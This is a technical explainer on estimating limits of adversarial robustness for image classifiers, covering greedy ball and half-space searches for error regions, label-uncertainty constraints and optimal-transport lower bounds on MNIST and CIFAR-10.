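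Each score measures how much a ball widens the gap between |B| and |A|, so the scores of all T balls add up to the final gap. Since |A| always ends at about αn, keeping this gap small also keeps the expansion small. A score can be negative, because a ball can add points to the region that earlier expansions already contain, without making the expansion any larger.

The algorithm does not use the labels and searches only for a region where errors would increase adversarial error the least. It is also greedy, so choosing the best ball at one step may rule out a better combination later, and there is no guarantee on how far the result is from the best union of T balls.

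### Twelve points on a line

This example uses the twelve points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 4.8, 9, 9.5, 14 and 20, with α = 1/4 and ε = 1. The region must contain three of them. A centre counts as its own first neighbour, at distance 0.

With one ball, k must be 3. The table gives the results for every possible centre.

| Centre | r | Points in the ball | r + ε | Points in the expanded ball | Score |
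|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any from 0 to 1.2 | 0.2 or 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 or 1.4 | 7 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 4 | 1 |

The smallest balls give poor results here. A ball of radius 0.2 around 0.6 contains three points, but its expansion contains the whole cluster of seven. The ball of radius 4.2 around 9 contains 4.8, 9 and 9.5. Its expansion adds only the point 14, so the estimate with one ball is 4/12.

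With two balls, k can be 2 or 3 at the first step. The ball around 9 with k = 2 has a radius of 0.5 and contains 9 and 9.5. Its expansion reaches from 7.5 to 10.5 and contains no other points, so the score is 0. Two other choices also score 0 and lead to the same result. One more point is needed, so k is 1 at the second step. A ball of radius 0 around 4.8 adds 4.8, and no other point lies within 1 of it. The region and its expansion contain the same three points, so the estimate is 3/12. This is the lowest possible value, since h can never be below α.

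The second ball also shows how an estimate can be too low. Under a continuous distribution, a ball of radius 0 has probability 0, so a fresh sample would almost certainly contain no point at 4.8. The region's true probability may therefore be well below the required quarter. Similarly, if enough training images lie more than ε from every other image, αn balls of radius 0 can give an estimate of exactly α, whatever the distribution. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues decided against building an error region from single images. An analyst therefore has to keep T small compared with αn and check the region on images that the search did not use.

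### The cost for MNIST and CIFAR-10

At each of T steps, the search tries n centres with up to αn values of k, and calculating a distance takes about d operations. Multiplying these gives O(αTn²d), the running time that Mahloujifar and colleagues state for the main part of the search.

| Dataset | n | d | α | T | αTn²d | n²d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.56 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
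| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.92 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

The formula describes how the work grows but omits a constant factor. In both rows αT is below 1, so the formula gives fewer operations than calculating the distance between every pair of images once, which takes work proportional to n²d. A simple implementation needs all these distances, because it must also count points that fall inside the expanded ball but are not among the αn nearest neighbours. It can store the distances and reuse them at every step and for every budget. At 100 billion operations per second, calculating them would take about half a minute for MNIST and 77 seconds for CIFAR-10.

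The quadratic growth makes the search slow on larger datasets. Searching a million 224 by 224 pixel colour photographs would take about 17 days at the same rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues expect that a better search could avoid the quadratic growth, and they leave finding one to future work. Until then, an analyst could search a random subset and use the remaining images to check the result.

### Results on four image datasets

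Mahloujifar and colleagues set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These values were roughly the clean error of good classifiers at the time. In the table, "region" is the share of images inside the balls, and "expansion" is the share within ε of the balls.

| Dataset | ε | T | Region, training | Expansion, training | Region, test | Expansion, test |
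|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 20 | 1.25% | 2.23% | 1.07% | 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 20 | 1.25% | 4.35% | 1.02% | 4.15% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 20 | 1.25% | 10.71% | 1.07% | 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5 | 5.00% | 5.22% | 5.16% | 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5 | 5.00% | 5.61% | 5.14% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5 | 5.00% | 6.38% | 5.12% | 6.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.58 | 10 | 5.25% | 7.84% | 5.07% | 7.77% |
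| Fashion-MNIST | 3.16 | 10 | 5.25% | 15.95% | 4.99% | 16.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.74 | 10 | 5.25% | 19.76% | 5.21% | 20.10% |
| SVHN | 0.3127 | 10 | 5.00% | 5.24% | 6.92% | 7.34% |
| SVHN | 0.6254 | 10 | 5.00% | 5.59% | 7.30% | 8.16% |
| SVHN | 0.9381 | 10 | 5.00% | 5.96% | 7.56% | 8.94% |

On MNIST at ε = 1.58, the share of test images doubles from 1.07% to 2.19%. At three times that budget, it grows more than ninefold. The growth is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the share rises from 5.14% to 5.83% at ε = 0.4905, or 69 more images out of 10,000. Most of the estimated adversarial error on CIFAR-10 is therefore clean error.

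The size of the balls helps explain this. The first CIFAR-10 ball must contain at least 500 images, and different photographs rarely lie within 0.75 of each other, so its radius must be many times the budget. Adding 0.49 to such a radius brings in few new images, provided the search has placed the ball where few images lie just outside it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues chose these unusual l2 budgets so that each ball would have roughly the same volume as the ball for a common l∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, 0.981 corresponds to an l∞ budget of 8/255. Equal volume does not make the attackers equally strong, since an l∞ attacker with that budget can move an image by an l2 distance of up to 1.74. The regions they built from boxes for l∞ grew from 5.94% to 18.13% of the test images, while the l2 balls grew from 5.12% to 6.56%.

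On the first three datasets, the training and test results are close, so the search did not just fit the training images. The region contains 1.25% of the MNIST training images, although the threshold is 1%. Since the algorithm stops near its target, the researchers probably set the target above 1% so that the region would still contain 1% of the test images.

SVHN is different because the balls contain 5.00% of the training images but between 6.92% and 7.56% of the test images. Chance cannot easily explain this difference with about 26,000 test images, and overfitting would normally make the test share smaller. The test images may follow a slightly different distribution. Each pair of test figures is still usable, but the last row should count as an estimate for a clean error of 7.56%.

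The choice of T is another possible source of error. For the l∞ experiments, Mahloujifar and colleagues selected the number of boxes that gave the lowest adversarial error on the test set. If they tuned the number of l2 balls in the same way, the test figures are slightly too low, because they used the test images to select the region. A third set of images, used only for the final measurement, would avoid this.

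### Comparison with half-spaces

Gilmer and colleagues had already looked for a favourable error region on MNIST using a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a hyperplane. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the training images vary most, and placed the hyperplane perpendicular to that direction, with 1% of the images beyond it. The half-space also contained 1% of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to the half-space was 6.59.

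This is much further away than the errors of real networks. Gilmer and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a clean error of 0.7%, and their attacks found errors at an average distance of only 1.3. They also cite an adversarially trained network with a clean error of 1.4% and an average distance of 5.0. The distance to a half-space depends heavily on its direction. A half-space along a direction in which the images barely vary contained 0.01% of the data but was only 0.084 away on average.

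An average distance does not give the adversarial error at a fixed budget, so Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how much the half-spaces grow at the budgets they used for the balls. The results below are for test images.

| Dataset | ε | Half-space, region | Half-space, expansion | Balls, region | Balls, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% | 3.92% | 1.07% | 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% | 9.73% | 1.02% | 4.15% |
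| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% | 23.40% | 1.07% | 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5.27% | 5.58% | 5.16% | 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5.27% | 5.93% | 5.14% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5.27% | 6.47% | 5.12% | 6.56% |

On MNIST, the balls roughly halve the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the two methods give almost equal estimates, and the half-space grows less than the balls at every budget. At ε = 0.981, it grows by 1.20 percentage points and the balls grow by 1.44. The expanded half-space is larger than the expanded balls at the two smaller budgets only because it starts from a larger region.

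A very large ball with a distant centre has an almost flat surface near the data, so a single ball can approximate any half-space on a finite dataset. The best union of five balls can therefore be at least as good as the half-space. The greedy algorithm failed to find such a region on CIFAR-10 because its centres had to be training images, or because placing balls one at a time led it to a different region.

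### Which way the estimate errs

A search may miss the best region, so the value it finds is only an upper bound on h, not a lower bound on adversarial error. For the twelve points, the best single ball gives 4/12, but a classifier that errs only at 4.8, 14 and 20 has clean and adversarial errors of 3/12, so 4/12 is not a lower bound on the adversarial error of every classifier.

On finite data, even the upper bound on h needs a sampling margin. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe their values as estimated lower bounds on the adversarial error of existing classifiers. The word "estimated" is needed because the values would be true lower bounds only if the search had found the best possible region, which neither the greedy algorithm nor the test data can establish.

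A region shows, up to the sampling margin, that concentration cannot be used to prove a stronger limit. If a set has 5.14% of the probability and its expansion has 5.83%, no theorem that assumes only a clean error of 5.14% can guarantee an adversarial error above 5.83% at that budget. Gilmer and colleagues interpret their half-space the same way, as a limit on any theorem of this type for MNIST.

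A learnable classifier need not have such an error region. The classifier defined by the five CIFAR-10 balls would mislabel every image inside them and correctly label every other image, including all the ambiguous ones. Specifying this classifier requires the true labelling, which is what a learning algorithm is meant to find. Training on labelled images also wouldn't normally produce errors on clear pictures just because they fall inside a particular ball.

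### Trained classifiers on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under attack. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, and also takes account of stronger attacks tailored to individual models. For l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, the top classifier, from 2023, has a clean accuracy of 95.54% and a robust accuracy of 84.97%, so its adversarial error is at least 15.03% on the images tested.

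*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks a 2024 model called MeanSparse first, with a robust accuracy of 87.28% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues rank that model second, presumably because another attack found more errors. Similarly, the largest MeanSparse model for l∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison but 73.10% in the RobustBench table. The lower figure is better to use, since an attack that fails to find an error doesn't prove that none exists. Bunzel also notes that the newest model in RobustBench is from 2024, so better classifiers may exist outside the ranking.

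The older classifiers in the next table come from a late-2020 version of the RobustBench ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Each error is 100% minus the reported accuracy.

| Classifier or region | ε | Clean error | Adversarial error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier from a 2019 conference paper | 0.5 | 10.95% | 33.56% |
| Classifier from a software library, 2019 | 0.5 | 9.17% | 30.76% |
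| Best classifier in late 2020 | 0.5 | 5.26% | 19.47% |
| Top RobustBench classifier, from 2023 | 0.5 | 4.46% | 15.03% |
| Five balls | 0.4905 | 5.14% | 5.83% |
| Five balls | 0.9810 | 5.12% | 6.56% |

The budgets and clean errors in the table do not match exactly, but the last row still allows a fair comparison. Expanding the same balls by 0.5 instead of 0.981 gives a smaller set, which contains at most 6.56% of the test images. Lowering the required clean error from 5.12% to 4.46% cannot raise h. So, up to the sampling margin, h is at most 6.56% at the top classifier's clean error and budget. This is at least 8.5 percentage points below the adversarial error already measured using attacks.

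The two sides also use different definitions of adversarial error, the original-label version for RobustBench and the error-region version for h. At ε = 0.5, the root mean square change across an image's 3,072 numbers is at most 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a change should almost never alter what a photograph shows, so the two definitions should nearly agree. They are less likely to agree on MNIST at ε = 4.74, which is enough to turn 22 black pixels white and could change one digit into another.

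In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues made similar comparisons with the classifiers available then. On MNIST at an l2 budget of 1.5, a classifier by Schott and colleagues had a clean error of 1.00% and a reported adversarial error of 20%. Twenty balls contained 1.08% of the images, and only 2.12% after their radii grew by 1.5.

### What the gap can mean

The gap on CIFAR-10 is strong evidence that concentration does not explain most of the adversarial error of trained classifiers. The likely faults in the comparison make the gap look too small, because a better search could only lower the bound on h and a better attack could only raise the error found for the classifier. Choosing T on the test set could have made the estimate too low, but with five balls the difference is unlikely to be close to 8.5 percentage points.

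Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that either more robust classifiers are possible or there is some other reason they are hard to learn. Later progress supports the first possibility for part of the gap. Between the 2019 library classifier and the top one from 2023, the difference between adversarial and clean error fell from 21.6 to 10.6 percentage points on the same dataset at the same budget. The image distribution did not change, so about half of the 2019 difference came from shortcomings in the earlier classifier or its training data.

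It is unclear whether the other half can also disappear. Gilmer and colleagues infer from their half-space that robustness on MNIST can still increase without reducing clean error. The half-space supports a slightly weaker claim, that concentration does not rule out such an improvement. There may be other obstacles, such as too few training images, ambiguous images close to the boundary between classes, or differently labelled images close to each other. The concentration function does not account for these because it depends only on the distribution of the inputs.

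Clean error still matters because h cannot be lower than it. Bunzel finds that the 20 classifiers in RobustBench's l2 ranking are on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate on clean data than ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar architecture. These additional errors count towards the adversarial error even if a defence stops every attack on correctly classified inputs. At least one classifier, MeanSparse, avoids this loss of accuracy and is 0.17 points more accurate than its reference classifier, although that reference has a different architecture.

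A small gap between a classifier's adversarial error and the estimate is harder to interpret than a large one. On MNIST with an l∞ budget of 0.3, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared a reported adversarial error of 10.70% with an estimate of 8.28%, and suggested that the classifier was close to the best robustness possible. But 8.28% is only the lowest value their search found. Another region might have a much smaller expansion. For l2 attacks on the same dataset, using balls instead of half-spaces halved the estimates. Showing that a classifier is close to the limit requires a lower bound on h, or some other lower bound on adversarial error, which a search for favourable regions cannot provide.

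## Half-spaces and label uncertainty as refinements of the estimate

The estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 could be too high if regions of another shape have smaller expansions, a problem that half-spaces address. The estimates could also be too low to be informative about trained classifiers, because the search ignores labels. A measure called label uncertainty addresses this second problem.

### The best region for Gaussian data

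In a standard Gaussian distribution, the d numbers in an input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, states that a half-space then has the least probable l2 expansion of all sets with the same probability. Only the distance along the direction perpendicular to the half-space's boundary matters, and along that direction the inputs follow a one-dimensional normal distribution. A half-space with probability α ends at Φ⁻¹(α), and its expansion ends at Φ⁻¹(α) + ε, so

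h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

For α = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33. Adding ε = 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.092. A classifier with a clean error of 1% therefore has an adversarial error of at least 9.2%, whatever the dimension.

Balls do worse than half-spaces on the same data. When d = 784, almost every input lies at a distance between 26 and 30 from the mean, so increasing a ball's radius by 1 can add many inputs. This raises the probability of a ball around the mean from 1% to about 18%, and that of a ball around a typical data point from 1% to about 12%. The expanded ball's probability approaches 9.2% as the centre moves further away, but the ball search only tries data points as centres.

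If the data vary more in some directions than in others, the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. With a standard deviation of s in that direction, the formula becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s). For s = 5, ε = 1 and a clean error of 1%, the lower bound on adversarial error is only 1.7%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves this and extends the lower bound to other norms, including l∞.

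The inequality can also give a lower bound on h for data that are not Gaussian. If a function turns standard Gaussian noise into images and stretches distances by at most a factor L, then h for the generated images is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L). Prescott and colleagues describe earlier work that estimated smoothness limits for generative models of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but caution that real images may follow a different distribution.

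### How the half-space search works

A half-space contains every input x with w · x ≤ t, where w is a direction of norm 1 and t is a threshold. Its l2 expansion is another half-space, with the threshold t + ε, so counting the data points in the expansion takes one dot product per point. Prescott and colleagues search for a good half-space as follows:

1. Find the principal components of the data, which are d perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.
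2. Use each component as a candidate for w. Also try versions in which every entry is raised to a power, keeping its sign, and rescale them to norm 1.
3. For each w, set t so that the half-space contains a share α of the data.
4. Count the data points with w · x ≤ t + ε, and keep the w with the lowest count.

Raising the entries to a power turns w towards a single coordinate axis. This helps against l∞ attacks, which move the threshold by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. That sum is 1 for an axis and can reach √d for other directions. An l2 attack moves the threshold by ε whatever the direction of w, so the powers matter much less, and the component with the greatest variance is the natural choice.

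For non-Gaussian data, the best region may not be a half-space. In the example with twelve points on a line, a half-space is everything to one side of a threshold. The best one containing three points starts at 9.5 and contains 9.5, 14 and 20. Expanding it by 1 adds the point 9, so the estimate is 4/12, while two balls achieved 3/12.

### Sample size and running time

Prescott and colleagues divide the error of any such estimate into three parts, which arise because the family of regions may not contain the best region, the sample may differ from the population, and the search may miss the best member of the family. Half-spaces are a smaller family than unions of balls, so they can increase the first part but should reduce the other two.

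The sampling argument uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of sets can divide in every possible way. For half-spaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Estimating the lowest expansion to within δ takes on the order of d log d / δ² sample points with half-spaces. With a union of T balls, it takes about T log T times as many, which is about 60 times when T = 20.

These orders of growth leave out large constants. By the explicit inequality in Prescott and colleagues' proof, a margin of one percentage point in 784 dimensions would take almost six billion images. The theory gives a reason to expect half-spaces to overfit less, but measuring the overfitting still requires held-out images.

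Finding the principal components takes work proportional to nd² + d³, and testing one direction takes nd. Testing all d components with S different powers therefore takes about Snd², which grows linearly with the number of points, while computing the distances for the ball search grows quadratically. On the CIFAR-10 training images, nd² is 0.47 trillion operations, against 7.7 trillion for those distances, so testing more than about 16 powers removes the saving, though one power may be enough for l2.

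Prescott and colleagues needed about two days to measure how their CIFAR-10 estimate changed with sample size at an l∞ budget of 16/255. They report that the earlier method was at least five times slower.

### Half-spaces against boxes and balls

Prescott and colleagues measured results only for l∞ attacks. For these attacks, the earlier method of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses boxes instead of balls. The table gives average shares of the test data, and "region" and "expansion" mean the same as before.

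| Data | α | l∞ budget | Boxes, region | Boxes, expansion | Half-space, region | Half-space, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, d = 784 | 5% | 1 | 6.21% | 89.75% | 5.20% | 26.37% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | 5.19% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 5.24% | 8.01% |
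| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% | 5.23% | 5.56% |

Only the Gaussian row has a known true value, 25.95%. The half-space estimate is 0.42 percentage points higher, which the slightly oversized region can explain. For α = 50%, the half-space estimate is 84.18% and the true value is 84.13%, while the search using boxes found no region whose expansion excluded any of the data. A half-space perpendicular to a coordinate axis expands equally under l2 and l∞, so the true values for this distribution are the same for both norms.

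The half-spaces also generalised well. Across all tested budgets on the image datasets, with a target of 5%, the half-spaces contained 5.14% to 5.34% of the test images, and the boxes contained 5.28% to 8.83%. On Gaussian data, about 1,000 samples were enough to bring the half-space estimate within one percentage point of the true value.

Half-spaces improve greatly on boxes, but not on l2 balls. In the comparison by Mahloujifar and colleagues, balls did better than half-spaces on MNIST and about equally well on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the l2 budgets are large. Even the smallest one they used on MNIST, 1.58, is more than the whole range of any single pixel, so the directions close to one axis that work well against a small l∞ budget are useless.

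CIFAR-10 is easier because its images vary so much in overall appearance. The half-space grew by only 1.2 percentage points at ε = 0.981. It would grow by the same amount on Gaussian data with a standard deviation between 9 and 10 perpendicular to its boundary, which is almost ten times ε.

Neither family is always better for l2, so an analyst can search both and keep the region with the smaller expansion on the training data. For CIFAR-10, the results from the two families agree, which strengthens the conclusion that concentration explains little of the adversarial error of trained classifiers.

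### Why a favourable region may be irrelevant

Randomly reassigning every label would make the classification task impossible to learn but would not change the concentration function. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that a realistic limit on robustness has to depend on the labels.

Zhang and Evans illustrate this with two equally likely classes, each following a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. The true labelling divides space halfway between the two means. They prove that the region with the smallest l2 expansion is a half-space on the side of one class facing away from the other. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, since they and all their neighbours have the same label. A nearest-neighbour rule would classify them correctly, and real errors would mostly occur near the boundary.

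For example, let the means be at −2 and 2 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The best region with a probability of 1% contains everything below about −4.05, and its expansion at ε = 0.5 has a probability of 3.0%. A learned classifier might place its threshold at 0.18 instead of 0, which also gives a clean error of 1% but an adversarial error of 7.5%. The lower bound of 3.0% still holds for this classifier, but it accounts for less than half of the adversarial error.

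### Label uncertainty as a constraint

Zhang and Evans want to exclude error regions made up of clear examples. To measure how clear an example is, they use the share of people who would give it each label:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share for the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label)

If an image is labeled "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat and 10% a dog, its label uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. An even split gives 1. If only 10% say "cat" and 90% say "dog", the value is 1.8, which suggests the assigned label is wrong. The label uncertainty of a region E, written LU(E), is the average label uncertainty of the inputs in it.

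The constrained concentration function adds a minimum γ for this average:

h(α, γ, ε) = inf { Pr(E_ε) : Pr(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ }

This is the lowest possible adversarial error for classifiers whose clean error is at least α and whose error region has label uncertainty of at least γ. The proof is the same as for the original function, with fewer regions to consider. Setting γ = 0 removes the constraint, and raising γ never lowers this minimum.

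The human labels come from CIFAR-10H, in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and the average is also below 0.1. About 2%, or 200 images, exceed 0.7. Zhang and Evans also mention about 400 images above 1.2, which is inconsistent with that figure.

They then measured the label uncertainty of the images that trained classifiers get wrong. For robust classifiers from RobustBench, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23. In their own training runs, it rose as the classifiers became more accurate. They therefore chose γ = 0.17, the low end of the RobustBench range.

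The limit does not apply to a classifier whose errors have an average label uncertainty below 0.17. A threshold of 0.17 also allows the region to contain many clear images. For example, if 10% of its images have a label uncertainty of 1 and the rest have 0.08, the average is 0.172. The constraint makes the region resemble the errors of trained classifiers in one respect, but does not ensure that any learning method would produce it.

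### The change to the ball search

Zhang and Evans keep the greedy search over balls centred at data points and add one test. For each candidate ball, the algorithm averages the label uncertainty of the data points that the ball would add to the region. It discards the ball if this average is below γ, then chooses the remaining ball with the lowest score, as before. The test adds little computation because the algorithm only needs to keep a running total as the ball grows.

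Every ball adds points with an average label uncertainty of at least γ, so the whole region meets the constraint on the training data. Testing each ball separately is stricter than necessary, because a ball of very ambiguous images could offset a ball of clear ones. The search rejects such combinations and may miss a better region.

In the example of twelve points on a line, suppose the seven clustered points each have a label uncertainty of 0.3 and the others have 0. With one ball and no constraint, the search chose isolated points and gave an estimate of 4/12. With γ = 0.17, it must reject every ball that contains only isolated points. The best remaining choice is a small ball inside the cluster, whose expansion contains all seven clustered points, so the estimate rises to 7/12.

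### Results for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10

Only the test images have human labels, so Zhang and Evans searched one half of them and measured the results on the other half. They used five balls, set α to 5%, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows their robustness figures converted to adversarial error on the held-out half, with the standard deviation across the repeats.

| ε | γ | Region | Expansion |
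|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.41% | 6.49% ± 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 5.36% | 8.30% ± 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6.00% | 7.78% ± 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 5.32% | 12.25% ± 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5.67% | 8.18% ± 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 5.69% | 17.13% ± 2.50 |

The constraint raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points at ε = 0.5, 4.5 at ε = 1 and 9.0 at ε = 1.5. The expansions on the two halves differ by less than one percentage point in every row, so the search did not simply fit the images it used.

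Zhang and Evans call the constrained estimates more accurate because these estimates are closer to the adversarial error of existing classifiers. This is weak evidence, because adding a constraint can only raise the true minimum, and Zhang and Evans took the threshold from the errors of those same classifiers. The constrained search could also end further from its optimum than the unconstrained search does. They compared half-spaces only without the constraint, so a half-space that meets the constraint might have a smaller expansion than the five balls.

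### Sensitivity to the threshold and the human labels

The l2 results cover only γ = 0 and γ = 0.17, so they do not show whether the estimate rises steadily or jumps near a threshold. The classifiers' range extends to 0.23, where the estimate could be noticeably higher.

Zhang and Evans prove a limit on how far a region's measured label uncertainty can be from its true value. If region probabilities are accurate to within δ, and the human label shares for an image have a total error of δ′ on average, the difference is at most

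(4δ + δ′) / (α − δ)

With α = 0.05 and perfect human labels, a sampling error of half a percentage point gives a limit of 0.44. With perfect sampling, an average label error of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.2. Both limits exceed the threshold of 0.17, so the theorem does not guarantee that the region meets the constraint on new images. Measuring the region's label uncertainty on the held-out half would be a more useful check, but Zhang and Evans report only the sizes of the region and its expansion on that half.

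The need for human labels also restricts the method to a few datasets. Zhang and Evans tried to replace these labels with confident learning, which uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to identify likely label errors. The images it identified only weakly matched those that people found ambiguous.

### The error that remains unexplained

Zhang (2022), in *From Characterizing Intrinsic Robustness to Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, concludes that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of the best defences "more fundamentally" than concentration does. The l2 results support this comparison, but uncertain inputs account for only a small part of the error. At ε = 0.5, the top RobustBench classifier has an adversarial error 10.6 percentage points above its clean error. The constrained region grows by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for the unconstrained one, which leaves 7.7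 points of the gap unexplained. This remainder could be larger, because a better search might find a constrained region that grows less.

Another experiment by Zhang and Evans suggests that most successful attacks start from fairly clear images. They let a classifier trained against l∞ attacks abstain on the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. This raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% on all test images to 60.4% on the rest, so the excluded images accounted for about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points of adversarial error. Ambiguity could still contribute to the remaining error if clear images lie within the perturbation budget of ambiguous inputs outside the dataset, but labels for the dataset's images are not enough to measure how often that happens.

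## Lower bounds on adversarial error from balls around samples

Labelled data can provide a proof that every classifier must make errors, because if an attacker can move two differently labelled points to the same place, no classifier is right on both. A search for a favourable error region cannot prove this.

We can find these cases by drawing a ball of radius ε around every data point. Each ball is the set of inputs the attacker can substitute for its center, so the attacker can move two points to the same input exactly when their balls intersect. The bounds below use the original-label version of adversarial error.

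### When points conflict

Two l2 balls of radius ε share a point exactly when their centres x and y are at most 2ε apart. If they are, the midpoint of x and y is within ε of both. Conversely, if the balls share a point z, the triangle inequality gives ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ ≤ 2ε.

For three or more points, a point z lies in every ball exactly when the ball of radius ε around z contains all the centres. The balls therefore share a point exactly when the smallest ball enclosing their centres has a radius of at most ε. Pairwise distances of at most 2ε do not guarantee this.

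Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, check this condition using only the distances between the points. If D is the matrix of squared distances and **1** is a list of ones, the sphere through all the points has radius

1 / √(2 × **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**)

provided that D has an inverse. For two points at distance s, this gives s/2. Sometimes a smaller ball still encloses all the points. In an obtuse triangle, for example, the smallest enclosing ball has the longest side as its diameter. Once an analyst has the distances, the check takes no more work for images than for points in the plane.

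### Why each conflict forces errors

A soft classifier assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and samples its answer from that distribution. The attacker must choose the perturbation before the classifier samples. An ordinary classifier is a soft classifier that gives one label probability 1 on each input, so a lower bound for all soft classifiers also holds for ordinary ones.

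For a data point v, let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to v's label anywhere in the ε-ball around v. The attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer on v to q_v but no further. If p_v is the probability of drawing v from the dataset, the adversarial error is 1 minus the sum of p_v q_v over all points.

Suppose several points with different labels conflict, and let z be a point shared by their balls. At z, the classifier gives the label of each point v a probability of at least q_v. Because these labels are all different, their probabilities at z add up to at most 1, and so do the values of q_v. If three points conflict, the classifier makes at least two errors on them on average.

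### Two classes

With two classes, every conflict is a pair of points, one from each class, and joining each pair with an edge gives a conflict graph. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute the lowest adversarial error exactly in this case.

A matching is a set of edges that have no points in common. Each edge in a matching forces at least one error, and the edges cannot share an error because they share no points. If there are n equally likely points and the matching has M edges, then

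adversarial error ≥ M/n

The largest matching gives the highest bound, and some classifier attains it. To construct that classifier, take a smallest vertex cover, which is a smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. No two of the remaining points conflict, so a classifier can assign each remaining point's label to its whole ε-ball and err only on the vertex cover. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest vertex cover of a two-class conflict graph has as many points as the largest matching, so this classifier's error equals the bound.

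In the example with ten numbers and ε = 0.4, the edges join −0.2 to 0.1, −0.2 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.1. The largest matching has two edges, and the points −0.2 and 0.1 form a vertex cover, so the lowest adversarial error is exactly 0.2. With two classes, Yang and colleagues' adversarial pruning removes a smallest vertex cover.

Bhagoji and colleagues reach this result through optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They set the cost of moving probability between two points to 0 if the points are at most 2ε apart and to 1 otherwise. If the classes are equally likely and C is the lowest cost of moving one class onto the other, then

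lowest adversarial error = (1 − C)/2

In the example, three of the five negative numbers have no partner they can move to at cost 0, so C is 0.6 and the formula again gives 0.2.

The transport formula also applies to continuous distributions. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with means at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the best attack moves every input by ε towards the other class. At ε = 0.5, this raises the lowest possible error from 2.3% to 6.7%, and a threshold at 0 is optimal with or without the attack. In higher dimensions, if the data vary more in some directions than in others, the best classifier generally depends on ε, so the classifier with the lowest clean error may not be the most robust. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport and derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

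Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching calculation to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. This required computing four million distances. They also trained networks against l2 attacks on the same tasks and found a gap between the networks' errors and the lower bound. Training stopped converging above ε = 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and above ε = 3.8 on MNIST.

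### The same constraints with cross-entropy

Neural networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), rather than the number of errors. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) keeps the constraints on q_v but minimises the sum of −p_v ln q_v.

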